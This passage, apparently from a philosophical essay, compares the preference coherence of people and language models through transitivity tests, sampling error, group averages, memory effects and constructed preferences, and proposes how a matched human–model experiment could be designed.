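In the first two columns, people appear much more coherent than the models. But researchers can estimate a person's choice probabilities only from repeated answers, and Wasson and colleagues say that human studies of morality commonly pool answers across different items. The third column may therefore be the fairer comparison, and there most of the models pass the same two tests that people do.

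Sampling error also makes it easier for people to pass tests of coherence. Someone who picks an option 40 per cent of the time has about a one in four chance of picking it in at least half of 20 trials. If a person chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time, the cycle could easily go undetected, but we would see it at once in a model whose probabilities we can read directly.

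On gambles, however, the models tested were more coherent than people. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* gave ten Llama models Tversky's gambles and some similar ones, presenting each pair 20 times in each of six formats. It found substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity in one of 300 tests and against a mixture of rankings in ten of 300. These rates are far below those in the replications with people.

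That doesn't show that Llama has better-organized desires. The researchers combined the answers from both presentation orders, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" wouldn't fail either test. The gambles also exploit a human tendency to overlook small differences in probability. A model that reads "29.17%" and "33.33%" may not have this tendency, and gambles designed around its weaknesses might produce more cycles.

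Chawla and colleagues compared their seven models with people on the same moral dilemmas. The effective number of rankings needed to describe the human choices was 2.57, well within the models' range. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59 per cent, broadly protected children and pregnant women. A second, with 26 per cent, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women, and a third accounted for the remaining 15 per cent.

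But the human data combined answers from many people. If 59 per cent of the answers came from people who always protect the vulnerable and 26 per cent from people who always protect the successful, the data could look like this even if every person were perfectly coherent. A model with 2.57 rankings would be about as divided as a large group of people, so we can't conclude that it would be as coherent as a typical person.

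May's experiment shows how misleading a group average can be. A majority of his students preferred the first partner to the second (39 to 23), the second to the third (57 to 5), and the third to the first (33 to 29). These majority preferences form a cycle, even though 45 of the 62 students had no cycle in their own preferences.

### What a matched experiment would need

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports a study in which people chose between artworks, between brands and between gambles. In each category, they saw ten pairs made from five items, 15 times each, so each person made 450 choices. The choices of people with damage to this part of the frontal lobes varied, but all of them fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity. The design keeps each person's answers separate and covers three kinds of choice.

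Researchers could give language models the same questions, with the same wording and ways to express indifference. They should draw 15 answers per pair from each model instead of reading its probabilities, then apply the same test to each person and each model separately. Longer lists would be impractical for people, since answering all 1,225 pairs from a list of fifty options 20 times each would take 34 hours at five seconds per choice.

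Memory is harder to match between people and models. A person who remembers choosing the library yesterday may choose it again to be consistent, which makes her look more coherent than her preferences are. A model can't do this if each question is asked in a new conversation, but if they are all asked in one conversation, it can consult every earlier answer, which people can't do. Researchers should therefore test models both ways, and test people in sessions a week apart with other questions in between, as Tversky did. If the human results fell between the two results for a model, the apparent difference in coherence might be due to memory.

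The options must also be about equally hard for people and models to choose between. The same two paintings may be nearly tied for a person and far apart for a model. One solution is to find, for each chooser, pairs in which it picks its favourite about 80 per cent of the time, and build the groups of three from those pairs. The choosers would face different items, but their comparisons would be similarly close.

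### Which human, and on which measure?

Even a perfectly matched experiment would not settle which people to compare language models with. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 university students compared motives and could call two of them equally important. About 60 per cent of the students never violated transitivity, and the average violation rate was 4 per cent. But the highest individual rate was 55 per cent, slightly above the 52 per cent that random answers would produce.

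If a model has to be as consistent as the average student, the least consistent student fails the same standard, although we wouldn't conclude that he wants nothing. A model that answers at random would meet any standard low enough for him to meet. We have plenty of other evidence about what he wants, such as his applying to university and eating lunch, so the stereotype of desire never depended on his answers to a questionnaire. A model that matched people on forced choices would match them on only a small part of the evidence.

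How a model compares with humans also depends on how we measure incoherence. Most of the American households that Echenique and colleagues studied had cycles in their food purchases, but the cycles typically cost them little. A model could have cycles as often as these households, or less often, but lose more money through each one.

Some animals choose consistently on simple tests. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues (2013) offered female fish three males in pairs and measured how long each female spent near each male. Random choices among three options would be transitive 75 per cent of the time. The researchers tested whether transitive patterns were more common than that, and concluded that the females' choices were transitive. A fish that ranks three males consistently has passed a much easier test than a person who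 ranks fifty outcomes consistently, so its lack of cycles doesn't show that it is more rational than May's students.

### Equal rates with different explanations

The main objection to the human standard is that a person and a model could have the same number of preference cycles for different reasons. Tversky's students apparently wanted both larger prizes and better chances, and simplified the choice by ignoring small differences. This explanation relies on their desires, and it predicts that their cycles should become rarer if something draws their attention to the small differences. If a model's cycles came from a bias toward certain option labels, they would give us no similar reason to attribute desires to it, even if they were just as common.

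Some cycles in human preferences may not be lapses. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) discusses Paul Anand's reply to Davidson, who compared preference to length. Anand compares it to matches between sports teams, where the best team may usually beat the second best but lose to a lower-ranked team that happens to have the right players against it. May's students might be similar. A student who always picks the partner with more advantages has no single ranking of the partners, but we can predict her choices from her desire for a partner who is intelligent, good-looking and rich.

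If a language model's cycles had an explanation of this kind, it too could still have desires. The model that judges one answer by accuracy, another by clarity and a third by completeness is a possible example. The human comparison is therefore more useful for showing which kinds of explanation are compatible with having desires than for setting a maximum number of cycles.

### Preferences made up at the moment of choice

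Some psychologists doubt that most preferences exist before someone asks about them. On this view, we construct a preference when we have to choose, and the reasons we give afterwards may be invented to explain the decision. If people can have desires without a stored ranking of their options, a model shouldn't need such a ranking to have desires either.

But we could also conclude that people have fewer desires than they think. The claim that human preferences are constructed lowers the standard for models only if we still count constructed preferences as real. An interpretationist can count them as real if they explain people's behaviour well, but then a model's preferences have to explain its behaviour well too.

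*Distinguishing Underlying, Inferred, and Expressed Preferences, Attitudes, and Beliefs* argues that many, but not all, of the mental states that govern our behaviour are constructed in context. It distinguishes three types of preference and points out that choices can be inconsistent according to one type but consistent according to another. For example, a shopper with no stable ranking of coffee brands might buy a different one every week because she always wants the cheapest bitter coffee.

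A preference constructed on the spot can still be stable. Most people have never considered whether they would rather have seventeen pens or a desk lamp. Someone with plenty of pens and a dark study can work out her answer from desires she already has, and will probably give the same answer next week. A language model could construct its preferences in the same way if something as stable as those desires determined its answers even when the wording, the order of the options and the conversation changed.
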